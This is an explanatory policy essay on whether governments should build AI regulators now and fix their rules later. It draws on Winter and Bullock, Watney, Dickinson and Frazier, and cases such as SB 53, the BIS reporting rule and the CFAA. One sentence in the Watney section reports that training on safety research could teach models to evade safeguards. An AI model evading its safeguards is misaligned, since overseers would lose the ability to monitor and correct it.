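# Building AI governance institutions early and improving them later: the argument and its critics

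## What the argument claims

Governments that want to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) can set up laws, agencies and treaties now, expecting to get some of the rules wrong, or wait until they know more or can agree on something better. One argument for starting now is that creating an institution, meaning a lasting set of rules together with the bodies that apply them, is harder than reforming one. On this view, a soundly designed institution is worth creating even if its first rules are flawed.

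Two hypothetical laws illustrate what "soundly designed" means. Both require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to publish a safety plan. Both apply to companies that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. The fixed law writes this threshold into the statute, while the adjustable law starts with the same threshold and has an agency revise it every year. On the day they take effect, the two laws put the same duties on the same companies. Suppose that two years later, engineers can get the same capabilities with a tenth of the computation, and a model that raises wide concern is trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, too few for either law to cover it. The agency lowers its threshold at the next review. The country with the fixed law has to pass a new bill, and the companies now below the threshold will lobby against it.

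At first the laws had the same content, meaning the particular rules in force, such as a threshold, a duty and perhaps a penalty. They differed in form, meaning an institution's powers, staff, sources of information and procedures for changing its own rules. Two years later, the differences in form had led to different rules.

Actual AI laws come close to both. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The Commission is responsible for amending that threshold through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under a power granted by the legislature (European Commission, *Article 51*). California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is nearer the fixed law, with a threshold of 10^26 operations in the statute (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). From 1 January 2027 a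 state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the Legislature can adopt a change, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out in *California's SB 53*. An earlier draft let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by rulemaking, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly.

Fixed numbers in laws can become outdated quickly. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, uses the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading model after spending, apparently, less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Earlier versions of the bill left the definition to regulators, and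 Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the dollar limit to assure startups that the law would reach only very large businesses. They also grant that agencies answer to voters less directly than legislatures do. The dollar limit would have made SB 1047 harder to reform but may also have made it easier to pass, so people who insist on well-designed laws may find them harder to enact.

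A law can also be flexible on one point and rigid on another. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, advised lawmakers to provide for replacing the metric behind a threshold as well as updating its value. If computation stops tracking danger, updating the number each year will not help much. The EU's lawmakers gave regulators wide discretion over which models pose systemic risk, but they fixed the model, rather than the company that makes it, as the target of regulation. Winter and Bullock report that this has already left companies unsure when a modified model counts as a new one.

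### The steps of the argument

The argument has no single founding text. This section assembles it from political science claims about how hard it is to create and change institutions, and from recent AI policy writing, including Winter and Bullock's case for building up regulators now while holding back burdensome rules.

1. The first rules for a fast-changing technology will be flawed, because lawmakers write them before anyone understands the technology's effects.
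2. Creating an institution costs more than reforming one that exists. The cost includes money and time, but above all the political effort of getting enough people to agree.
3. The form of an institution affects how easily reform comes.
4. Good form therefore has instrumental value, meaning value as a means to later improvement, on top of whatever the first rules achieve.

The practical conclusion is that a government should accept a flawed first law or agreement on a matter if its form is sound.

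Few people dispute that early rules go wrong. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American attempt to get ahead of home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. People who would rather wait argue from the same kind of case. The dispute is over the claim that creating an institution takes more effort than reforming one. If the two took equal effort, a government could wait, learn, and write a better law as easily as it could repair a bad one.

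Building early is not necessarily better, even if creating an institution takes much more political effort than reforming it. Suppose that creation takes 10 units of effort and reform takes 4. A government that builds early and corrects later uses 14 units, while one that waits and gets the law right at the first attempt uses 10. Building early is better only under some further assumption. Creation may become harder as the industry grows richer and better connected, so that the later law would take 20 units. The need for strict rules may arise suddenly, when a government can muster 4 units in the few months available but not 10. Or the flawed early rules may do enough good in the meantime to justify the extra effort, though they may also do harm. The institution's form matters because it can make reform easier, say by reducing the effort from 4 units to 2. But a power to revise a threshold,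 for example, helps only if the agency uses it.

### Creating, keeping, improving and weakening

Discussions of whether institutions "last" or "adapt" often run together four different events. Evidence about one of them is not evidence about another.

| Event | In the threshold example | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Creating | A legislature passes a law where none existed | How many attempts fail, and how long success takes |
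| Keeping | The law stays in force with the same number | How long laws and agencies survive |
| Improving | The agency lowers the number to catch a dangerous model | Amendments, and what they did |
| Weakening | The agency raises the number until no company meets it | Repeals, budget cuts, narrower rules |

Survival is the easiest of these to count, so it turns up most often. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson 2000), which many later writers rely on, describes a study by Theda Skocpol of 58 American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1% of the population, or half that for single-sex groups. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that mark for at least five decades, and 10 were still above it a century or more after their founding. This is good evidence that large organisations persist, but it doesn't show whether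 any of the 40 got better at its work. It could also worry a reformer, since whatever keeps an organisation going may also stop it changing.

The political scientist Kathleen Thelen (2013) repeats the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's point that the factors that create an institution may not be the ones that sustain it. For example, a legislature may pass an AI law because of a scandal, but the law may survive because companies have grown used to it and would not want a stricter version.

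Improving an institution and weakening it are the hardest pair to tell apart, because the same procedure often allows both. A law that lets an agency adjust a threshold does not oblige it to move the threshold in the right direction. For example, the Biden administration proposed a reporting rule for frontier models under an executive order, without needing a new statute, and officials dropped it after President Trump revoked the order. So an institutional form that makes change easy does not necessarily favour reform.

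### Path dependence and lock-in

Path dependence means that earlier choices make later ones easier or harder. Pierson distinguishes a broad use of the term, in which earlier events simply affect later ones, from a narrow use, in which a country that has started down a track finds it very hard to reverse. He takes the narrow use from the political scientist Margaret Levi and keeps to it because the claim that "history matters" explains little.

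He illustrates it with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another ball of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, and the chance of red on the next draw rises from one half to two thirds. Once the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, another red draw raises the chance only to 51 in 101. So the early draws, which are mostly luck, largely decide the mixture the urn settles into, and nobody could have predicted it beforehand. Lock-in is the extreme case, in which an arrangement can hardly change, even if another would serve better.

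Pierson adapts four conditions that produce this pattern from the economist Brian Arthur, and all of them could apply to an AI law. The first is high set-up costs, which make an agency worth keeping once it has hired its staff and built its testing laboratory. The second is learning, as compliance officers and inspectors get better at working with the rules they have. The third is coordination, which strengthens the pattern when other states copy the law's definitions and companies want one standard everywhere. The fourth is that people adapt their plans to what they expect to last, which helps it last.

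These forces would protect a good institutional form against opponents, but they would also protect bad rules, because companies and inspectors adapt to the particular threshold as well as to the agency behind it. The argument for building early requires an institution that becomes hard to remove while its rules stay easy to change. Pierson's article gives this some support, since he finds policies generally easier to alter than the basic rules of formal institutions. But he also observes that designers usually make both difficult to overturn, and that in politics improvement by trial and error is "far from automatic". He adds that governments can sometimes force a change of course, as the British government did in moving to the metric system, but there the cost of switching was fairly low and the main problem was getting everyone to move together.

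Ebbinghaus (2005) asks scholars to distinguish two kinds of path dependence. One is like a trail that walkers wear into the ground without planning to, by following those who went before. The other is like a fork in the road, where a traveller has to choose. Passing a first law resembles the fork, because legislators know they are choosing and can ask what each option will allow later. The habits that companies and officials then form around the law are more like the trail. Legislators can design the first law well, but much of the later resistance to reform may come from habits that nobody chose.

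### The timing dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in 1980 why regulators keep acting at the wrong time. Early in a technology's life, society can still steer it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive. Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* quotes a short version that begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*, presents this as a strict dilemma, with two alternatives that both have bad results. On that reading, the way out is to make one alternative less bad, and the argument for early institutions tries to do this by making late changes easier.

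Collingridge proposed a similar remedy. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) explains that he wanted decisions to be corrigible, so that people can find and repair a mistake quickly and at low cost. He called the cost of the repair the "control cost". He was writing about power stations and irrigation schemes rather than statutes, but the adjustable threshold fits his prescription well. A large new regulator fits it less well. When nobody knows the control cost in advance, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, and he counted long lead times and dependence on specialised infrastructure among the marks of an inflexible technology. An agency that takes years and a great deal of money to build has a long lead time and high fixed costs.

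The dilemma is sharper for AI than for most technologies because AI capabilities change within months, while a statute can take years. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Collingridge worried that the technology would become entrenched, and Bengio and colleagues add that the regulation can too. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect. They also warn that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that starts only when the risks are unmistakable will probably start too late.

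Among people who accept all of this, some would build institutions early and correct the rules later, some would wait or pass only laws that expire, and some would hold out for stronger rules. They disagree about whether reforming an institution is easier than creating one, whether governments have improved flawed first versions, which design features make improvement more likely, and whether AI will leave enough time and political power for correction.

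## The case for building institutions first and correcting the rules later

In their April 2026 essay, Winter and Bullock advise governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and to build, as fast as they can, the ability to regulate well later. They call this strategy "radical optionality" because they want governments to keep as many choices open as possible.

Proponents of building institutions first start from four assumptions. The first is that there is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The second is that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what dangers they will bring or how best to manage them. The third is that a technology with civilian and military uses on that scale will eventually need some government oversight. The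 fourth is that governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

Winter and Bullock do not defend the first assumption, and readers who think transformative AI is hype have little reason to accept the rest. The fourth assumption resembles the premise that creating an institution is harder than reforming one, but it concerns time rather than political effort. A government could have enough votes and still lack staff who can test a model. Staff also learn by doing the work. If an agency first handles confidential company data during an emergency, Winter and Bullock expect it to protect the data poorly and make worse decisions, harming both the companies and the public.

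They illustrate this with a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, that the American government will suddenly take over the most advanced AI development, perhaps starting in 2027 or 2028. They don't share his certainty, but they think preparing for such a project would make it go better and might help officials find alternatives to it.

The word "radical" refers to the budget. Winter and Bullock say governments should use an "almost unlimited" amount of money, effort and political capital to prepare. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes a milder wording, "an extraordinary amount", in his newsletter *Import AI 456*. Winter and Bullock argue that even a 5% chance of a measure achieving something justifies this many times over. That is plausible for money, if one accepts the first assumption. It is less plausible for political capital, because legislators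 who use up their goodwill on a testing office may have none left for later rules.

### What they would build now

Most of the measures help governments gather information. Transparency requirements, such as those in California's and New York's laws, make companies publish facts about their models. Reporting requirements make them give more sensitive facts to an agency in confidence. Winter and Bullock would leave reporting to the federal government, because states generally can't store such information securely or do much with it. Next, independent or government auditors would check whether companies follow their own safety plans.

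They would also protect employees who warn the government about dangers, even if nobody has broken a law. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. A company could probably have legally released a similar model to the public without warning.

Winter and Bullock consider hiring the most important measure. Companies can pay many times what governments offer, so they suggest a reserve corps of private experts whom officials could call in during an emergency. In the EU, they would resist pressure to balance nationalities among the staff. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding of the American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock want Congress to write CAISI into law, fund it properly and widen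 its mandate. They also want voluntary standards for protecting models against theft, which the government could make a condition of federal contracts.

The last item on the list is to avoid early and broad pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, and Winter and Bullock infer that it would probably not reverse such a moratorium or quickly replace the lost state laws with federal ones.

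That reasoning also creates a difficulty for people who want to build institutions early. Amending a federal statute takes another act of Congress, which faces many of the same obstacles as the first. Federal reform is likely to be much easier than creation only where the first law lets an agency make the changes.

### Their answers to the market and to precaution

Some writers, such as the libertarian Adam Thierer, would let AI companies experiment freely while the government enforces existing laws and encourages voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock accept much of this view, and think that overregulation of nuclear power has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people through air pollution that cheap nuclear energy could have prevented. But hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, they argue, and transformative AI might matter as much in war. They conclude that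 the hands-off view usually depends on a tacit belief that AI will not become that powerful. They add that a government with no experts may panic once the danger is obvious, and regulate more harshly or clumsily than a prepared one.

The comparison with nuclear weapons supports some regulation eventually but doesn't settle when to start. Winter and Bullock think detailed rules would have been foolish before anyone was developing the weapons. They argue for starting on AI now because capacity takes years to build. They make the same point to people who favour private regulators that compete for companies' business, arguing that even those schemes need a competent government office to license and supervise the regulators.

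Other critics want strict rules immediately, such as a ban on AI research or licences only for systems that developers have proved safe. They often appeal to the precautionary principle, which in its strict form forbids a risky activity until someone shows it to be safe. Winter and Bullock reject the strict form because regulation can also do harm. They think their strategy may be compatible with the EU's milder version, which weighs the consequences of acting against those of not acting.

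They give a more careful answer to the argument that human extinction would be an infinite loss, so that even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. They reply that authoritarian states would almost certainly go on developing AI if democracies stopped, and that AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so its benefits could be infinite too. Since this leaves possible infinities to weigh against each other, they rely on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run. This is hard to square with their first assumption, because if transformative AI can fairly be compared only to farming and industry, the record of ordinary inventions is a poor guide to it.

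Supporters of anticipatory governance think regulators can foresee problems well enough to write rules in advance, but Winter and Bullock think governments have a terrible record at this. In an interview, *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026), they also discussed the risk that Europe will make rules without the expertise to enforce them.

These doubts lead Winter and Bullock to a narrower position than "pass a flawed law and fix it". Because they consider regulatory regimes hard to change, they would set up an institution now, with staff, information and legal powers, but postpone most of the substantive rules, leaving few flawed ones to correct. Their approach depends mainly on trained staff and good information being useful whatever rules turn out to be necessary, whereas accepting a bad threshold for the sake of a good agency depends on someone being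 able to change the threshold later.

### Institutions that the next government can inherit

Caleb Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* (July 2026), quotes Winter and Bullock with approval but focuses more on what happens after the first decision. Watney heads public policy at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, where he is setting up a team to strengthen the institutions that will deal with powerful AI. He doubts that any single law, treaty or technical breakthrough will settle the matter.

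He also thinks it is surprisingly hard to know which technical limits to enforce today. Two or three years ago, he says, AI safety researchers agreed that models should be trained on their research, so that the models would understand what people wanted from them. The emerging view is that this research should be left out, because it can also teach models to evade safeguards. A legislature that had written the earlier advice into law would now need to repeal it.

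Watney wants institutions that can act on new information and keep mistakes "fixable, not permanent". His suggestions include a body that investigates AI accidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for transport, and a laboratory that spends heavily on controlled tests of how dangerous the strongest models can be. He also wonders whether people could start technical bodies outside government and attach them to the bureaucracy later, so that legislators would have less to build themselves.

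Watney expects the big decisions to come suddenly. In his view, policy barely changes for years and then changes all at once, usually after a shock. Within a year of the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the United States had created NASA and the defence research agency DARPA and passed the National Defense Education Act. Watney wants trained people and well-vetted bills ready for a similar moment in AI.

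The Sputnik case supports preparation, but it also somewhat weakens the claim that creating institutions is the hard part, because the government built new agencies within months once it was frightened enough. It built on existing organizations, though. NASA took over the staff and laboratories of an older aeronautics committee.

Institutions also have to survive elections. Watney warns that if people come to identify an idea with one party, the other party may define itself against it, and a new administration may gut what the last one built. He wants institutions to have enough support in both parties to be "inherited and revised". The Biden administration's reporting rule never had that support. Officials based it on the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial supplies for national defence, and some conservatives objected to that legal basis.

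CAISI may do better. Watney sees essentially no downside to a well-funded CAISI, and he blames the delay largely on inertia and low political interest. It would cost about $84 million a year for CAISI to carry out President Trump's own AI plan. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte to establish the office in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill was part of a larger bipartisan package, and no bill in that package had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

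Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The Russian newspaper Ведомости reported that Obernolte hoped to pass the legislation, with $100 million a year for CAISI until 2029, before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027 (*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026). Its headline describes this as a Republican attempt to entrench weak regulation. The bill could be both that and an attempt to build an institution, because a party that expects to lose power has good reason to create an institution quickly and to choose provisions that its opponents will find hard to change.

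Even an institution that survives may become less useful to whoever inherits it. When Bullock (2026) restated the case for optionality in a July article, one reader replied that the Supreme Court had just ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence. The president can now remove its commissioners at will, which the reader thought would make it very difficult to build an expert staff.

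### A two-period illustration

An example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose there are two periods, and at the start a government can either enact a flawed law or wait. The flawed law is worth v in each period it is in force, and v is negative if the law does more harm than good. Good rules would be worth V = 100 in the second period. Let r be the chance of having good rules by then if the government enacts the flawed law, and c the chance if it waits. If reform fails, the flawed law stays in force, and if a government that waited passes nothing, the outcome is worth 0.

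A government that enacts the law gets v in the first period. In the second it gets V with probability r, and v again with probability 1 − r. Its expected total is

v + rV + (1 − r)v = (2 − r)v + rV.

A government that waits can expect cV. Enacting is therefore better when

v > −(r − c)V / (2 − r).

If r is 0.5 and c is 0.2, the right-hand side is −0.3 × 100 / 1.5, or −20. A law that does harm of less than 20 in each period is worth having, because it raises the chance of good rules from 20% to 50%. At exactly −20 the two choices are equal, because the law's expected harm over the two periods is 30 and the expected value of good rules also rises by 30, from 20 to 50.

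This result assumes that governments learn equally well either way, that there are only two periods, and that the law never gets worse. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different results.

| Change to the example | Lowest v at which enacting is as good as waiting |
|---|---|
| None (r = 0.5, c = 0.2) | −20 |
| The first law does not help (r = 0.2) | 0 |
| The first law gets in the way (r = 0.1) | about +5 |
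| Governments that wait learn more, and their good rules are worth 150 | about −13 |
| A third period, with the same chances of success again | about −39 |
| A 0.3 chance that the law changes into one that does harm of 100 | 0 |

The difference between r and c matters most. If a flawed law doesn't make good rules more likely, it has to be worth having for its other benefits. If it makes them less likely, perhaps because voters think the problem is solved, those benefits have to be large enough to make up for that.

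Extra time favours enacting a law, since good rules then have longer to produce benefits. But the table uses the same chance of reform for the third period as for the second, and companies that have adapted to a rule may resist change more as the years pass. The last row shows the risk of making laws easy to amend. If the procedure that allows a 50% chance of improvement also allows a 30% chance of serious damage, the government should no longer tolerate any harm from the first law.

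In the example, Winter and Bullock need a weaker condition to hold than a supporter of flawed laws does. They say their measures would do good and cost industry almost nothing, so v would be near zero or positive. In that case, r only has to be larger than c. Nobody has measured either chance, but researchers can at least check the claim about costs.

### Do the measures cost industry almost nothing?

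Winter and Bullock say that their measures would put only negligible burdens on AI companies and that taxpayers would bear the cost. Their boldest example is a reporting rule, since abandoned, that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in 2024 under Biden. They say its total burden would have amounted to one email every few months from each of about five companies.

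Under the rule proposed in the *Federal Register* (2024), a company would have had to email BIS each quarter if it was training a model using more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. BIS would then have sent questions about its training plans, its security measures, its safety test results and who possessed the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete reply and seven days to respond to further questions.

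BIS estimated that the work would take a total of 5,000 hours a year, spread across at most 15 companies. Split among 15, that is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one person. If only five companies shared the same total, each would need 1,000 hours.

Trade groups thought the estimate too low. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) called it a vast underestimate and asked for reports once or twice a year, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted them only once a year. For *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Will Rinehart asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the first year's work. Their answers were 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. These are guesses, but official figures can be unreliable too. Rinehart cites a government audit of such estimates that found one too low by as much as $270 million and another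 too high by more than 12 million hours.

He also mentions an executive at a payments company who estimated the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Even the higher figure is less than 1% of SB 1047's $100 million threshold. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, likewise found the costs minimal next to those of developing large models in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models*. Winter and Bullock were wrong about the single email, but "negligible" seems fair for companies of this size.

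The rule could also impose burdens beyond the hours needed to comply. CCIA worried about sending trade secrets to the government by email and asked for stronger protection, including an exemption from public records requests. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) warned that reporting could burden open-source projects most. Winter and Bullock concede that publishing sensitive information can hurt innovation, that badly drafted whistleblower rules could help employees take trade secrets, and that audits are more burdensome than reports. But they argue that careful drafting and supervision by elected officials can limit these problems. They also point out that none of the AI companies the rule would have covered objected to its basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes.

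That is good evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, which can easily afford a compliance team. The burden was light partly because the threshold was so high that it covered few companies. If regulators later lowered the threshold to catch cheap but dangerous models, smaller companies would have to report as well. BIS also expected to update its threshold, but said that doing so might limit how many more companies the rule covered as the industry grew. A successful reform might therefore cost more than the first version of the law, and an estimate made at the start will not include the added cost.

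Another risk is that reports cost little but teach officials little. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, praises SB 53 as a better first step than SB 1047 but criticises its quarterly summaries of risk assessments, which large developers must file even when nothing has changed. The think tank fears "bureaucratic sludge" that buries the useful information. It adds that if the filings became routine, legislators might turn to heavier regulation.

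### The hammer

Many critics' main concern is what governments might do with their new capacity. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, a response to a different proposal, Kristian Stout (2026) warned against fixes that simply hand policymakers a hammer labelled "AI". Winter and Bullock address the same objection. They cannot promise that nobody will abuse the new powers, but they think deliberately keeping regulators weak is short-sighted, and they rely on legislatures and, in the United States, the White House to supervise the regulators. Bullock adds that if public demand for regulation surges, companies might prefer a government that can regulate competently.

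They say that most of their measures are not easily abused. A government that is very good at testing models, for instance, gains little power over its citizens. Because of the risk of abuse, they left out others' proposal to expand emergency powers such as those in the Defense Production Act. They cite the dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, in which they think the government was using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a company over a contract negotiation.

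Clark agrees with all their recommendations but is less confident that the powers are safe. He notes that a determined government can usually find a more forceful version of an authority than its drafters imagined. The reporting rule is a mild example, in which BIS proposed to require quarterly reports from AI developers under its power to study the country's industrial base. Winter and Bullock approve of such reports, but another administration could stretch the same power for a purpose they would not like.

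Voluntary testing may already be developing into stronger oversight. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asked agencies to design a voluntary scheme that would let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before its developer shared it with other trusted partners. The order ruled out mandatory licensing. On 10 November a Democrat, Josh Gottheimer, and a Republican, Mike Lawler, introduced a bill to make government reviews compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Under the bill, the National Security Agency would examine each model, and companies would generally have to follow its recommendations before release.

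This took five months, as someone who worries about hammers will notice, but the bill has not passed. Elected legislators of both parties wrote it, and they are the people Winter and Bullock want to make such decisions. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. Congress could hardly require those reviews without government staff able to do them, and Winter and Bullock want to hire such staff before anyone needs them.

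## The case for waiting, or for laws that expire

Someone can accept most of the argument for building early and still prefer to wait because they don't share its optimism about reform. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier 2025) makes the best short case for this view. Gregory Dickinson teaches law at the University of Nebraska, and Kevin Frazier studies AI and law at the University of Texas. Like Winter and Bullock, they expect legislators who act quickly to get the details wrong, but they also expect the mistakes to stay on the books long after the technology has changed. They would therefore leave AI mostly to the existing law on negligence, defective products and defamation, and have legislators pass narrow, temporary statutes to fill gaps.

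On this view, the flawed first law in the two-period example hinders later improvement, so r, the chance of good rules after enacting it, may be lower than c, the chance after waiting.

### How a statute becomes sticky

Dickinson and Frazier call statutes "sticky". Suppose a state requires every large AI model to pass a yearly audit. Developers reorganise their testing around the audit, auditing firms hire staff, and customers start asking for audit certificates. Even if the audits catch nothing, the auditors would lose business if the law were repealed. The biggest developers may not mind keeping it, since they have paid for compliance departments that smaller rivals can't afford. The people who would gain from repeal are scattered, and some haven't started their companies yet.

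A law that is hard to change can also affect people outside the place that passed it. A company that sells in every American state will often build one product that meets the strictest state's rule, so California or the EU can in effect set terms for everyone. People elsewhere then live under a rule that their own legislators never passed and can't amend.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, published in a Harvard law journal in January 2026, Dickinson looks at who writes such laws. In 2018, California's legislators hurried through the California Consumer Privacy Act to head off a privacy ballot initiative funded by a property developer. They relied partly on wording from lobbyists, who obtained vaguer definitions and softer requirements. Dickinson grants that the act still gave people more rights over their data. But the legislature could not have amended the initiative if it had passed, so technology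 companies had good reason to prefer an act that they could lobby legislators to amend.

Dickinson doubts that handing the details to an agency solves the problem. Citing the legal scholar Thomas McGarity, he describes American rulemaking as so burdened by required analyses, reviews and expected lawsuits that agencies often avoid updating their rules. If he is right, an American agency might not make the yearly revisions that the adjustable threshold depends on.

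### Furniture, impact statements and computing thresholds

Dickinson and Frazier give three main examples of rules that were hard to change or badly aimed, and the furniture one holds up best. In 1972 California told a state bureau to write a flammability standard for upholstered furniture, and in 1975 the bureau produced Technical Bulletin 117, according to Chemical Insights (2022). *Flame Retardants*, an account by the American Home Furnishings Alliance, a trade association, confirms that the bulletin became a de facto national standard. Manufacturers across the country put flame-retardant chemicals into foam so their furniture would pass an open-flame test. They later phased out the PBDEs, a dangerous group of these chemicals.

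The rule was more flexible than a typical statute. The California Bureau of Household Goods and Services, which administers it, describes its standards as performance-based, with no required material or manufacturing method. The legislature had also left the test to the bureau, so it could be changed without a new statute. California still took 38 years, until 2013, to replace the open-flame test with a smouldering test that furniture can pass without added chemicals. For part of that time there was pressure to keep the old test, as consumer advocates in the 1980s and 1990s often warned people not to buy furniture without the bulletin's label.

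This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on delegation to make reform easy. But the corrected rule spread too. In 2020 Congress ordered the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission to adopt the 2013 version nationwide, as the agency's *Standard for the Flammability of Upholstered Furniture* explains. Congress could copy that version because California had already revised the rule.

Environmental impact statements are a weaker example. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of projects they carry out, fund or approve. Dickinson and Frazier point out that there is little information on the costs and benefits of these studies, and that an average statement may cost $250,000 to $2 million. Both points come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office. However, GAO's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014) gives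 the dollar range as a 2003 estimate for a "typical" statement. Full statements make up less than 1% of the analyses under the act, and about 95% are short exclusions for kinds of project that have no significant impact. The auditors also list benefits that nobody has measured in dollars, such as finding design problems before they become expensive.

So the auditors found that data was missing, not that the act had failed. That still supports Dickinson and Frazier's case, because a compulsory review would have made somebody collect the figures during the act's first four decades.

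Dickinson and Frazier say that California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act set computing thresholds that many more models than intended have passed or soon will. This was mostly a prediction, because when they wrote, the governor had vetoed SB 1047 and the RAISE Act was still a bill. SB 1047 also had the $100 million cost limit, which works in the opposite direction. As computing gets cheaper, more models pass a fixed number of operations, but each of them costs less. Winter and Bullock criticise SB 1047 for covering too few models. Either complaint could turn out to be right, which is a good reason not to fix a number in a statute, but it doesn't show that a law with an adjustable number would fail.

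Dickinson's longer article gives a better-documented example. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to stop hackers from breaking into government computers. In 1996 it extended the act to practically every computer connected to the internet and let private parties sue. The act also covered anyone who "exceeds authorized access". Once every office had computers, prosecutors could argue that an employee who checked personal email against company policy had committed a federal offence. Courts disagreed for decades about what the phrase meant, until the Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021 by six votes to three.

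The correction took 35 years, and the main amendment during that time made the problem worse. This is strong evidence that a legislature's power to amend a law doesn't guarantee improvement. It also complicates Dickinson's preference for courts, since they took decades to settle the meaning of a few words. He could fairly answer that Congress wrote those words.

### Leaving it to the courts

The common law is the body of rules that judges have built up by deciding cases and following earlier decisions. It has no special rules for AI, and Dickinson thinks it rarely needs any. Defamation is an example. ChatGPT once produced a false statement that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had been in prison for bribery. Under existing American law, a publisher is generally liable for a false and damaging statement if the publisher was at fault, no matter who or what composed the words. A phone company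 has faced liability for misprinting a repair shop's slogan. An AI company could therefore be liable if it designed its model badly, or if it learned about a falsehood and kept publishing it despite having a chance to correct it.

Accidents are harder. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, nobody may be able to say whether the code, the training data or some interaction between systems caused it. Dickinson thinks courts have several ways to cope:

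- They can apply strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness.
- They can presume carelessness when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through carelessness, and leave the defendant to prove otherwise. Lawyers call this doctrine *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". In litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated suddenly, a court let the case go ahead in 2013 even though the plaintiff's expert couldn't identify the software bug.
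- They can compare the system's record with the average harm that people and AI systems cause when doing the same task, as the law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposes.

A court can also leave the victim without compensation, and Dickinson thinks private insurance covers such losses more efficiently than no-fault liability would.

Dickinson and Frazier like this system because judges decide only what the facts in front of them require, and because lawsuits bring out facts that no legislator could have predicted. Dickinson adds an argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the knowledge needed to plan for a society is scattered among millions of people and that no central body can collect it. Dickinson also observes that scientists still can't say, after a century of research, whether moderate drinking is good or bad for people, so he sees little hope of writing wise laws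 about generative AI now.

Dickinson makes the same case with his history of elevators. Courts mostly handled early accidents with the ordinary rules on reasonable care, while legislatures wrote odd special ones. New York barred women from operating elevators before 7 a.m., and Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people. But special statutes also required safety clutches and automatic doors. Dickinson mentions these requirements in a footnote and doesn't estimate how many lives they saved.

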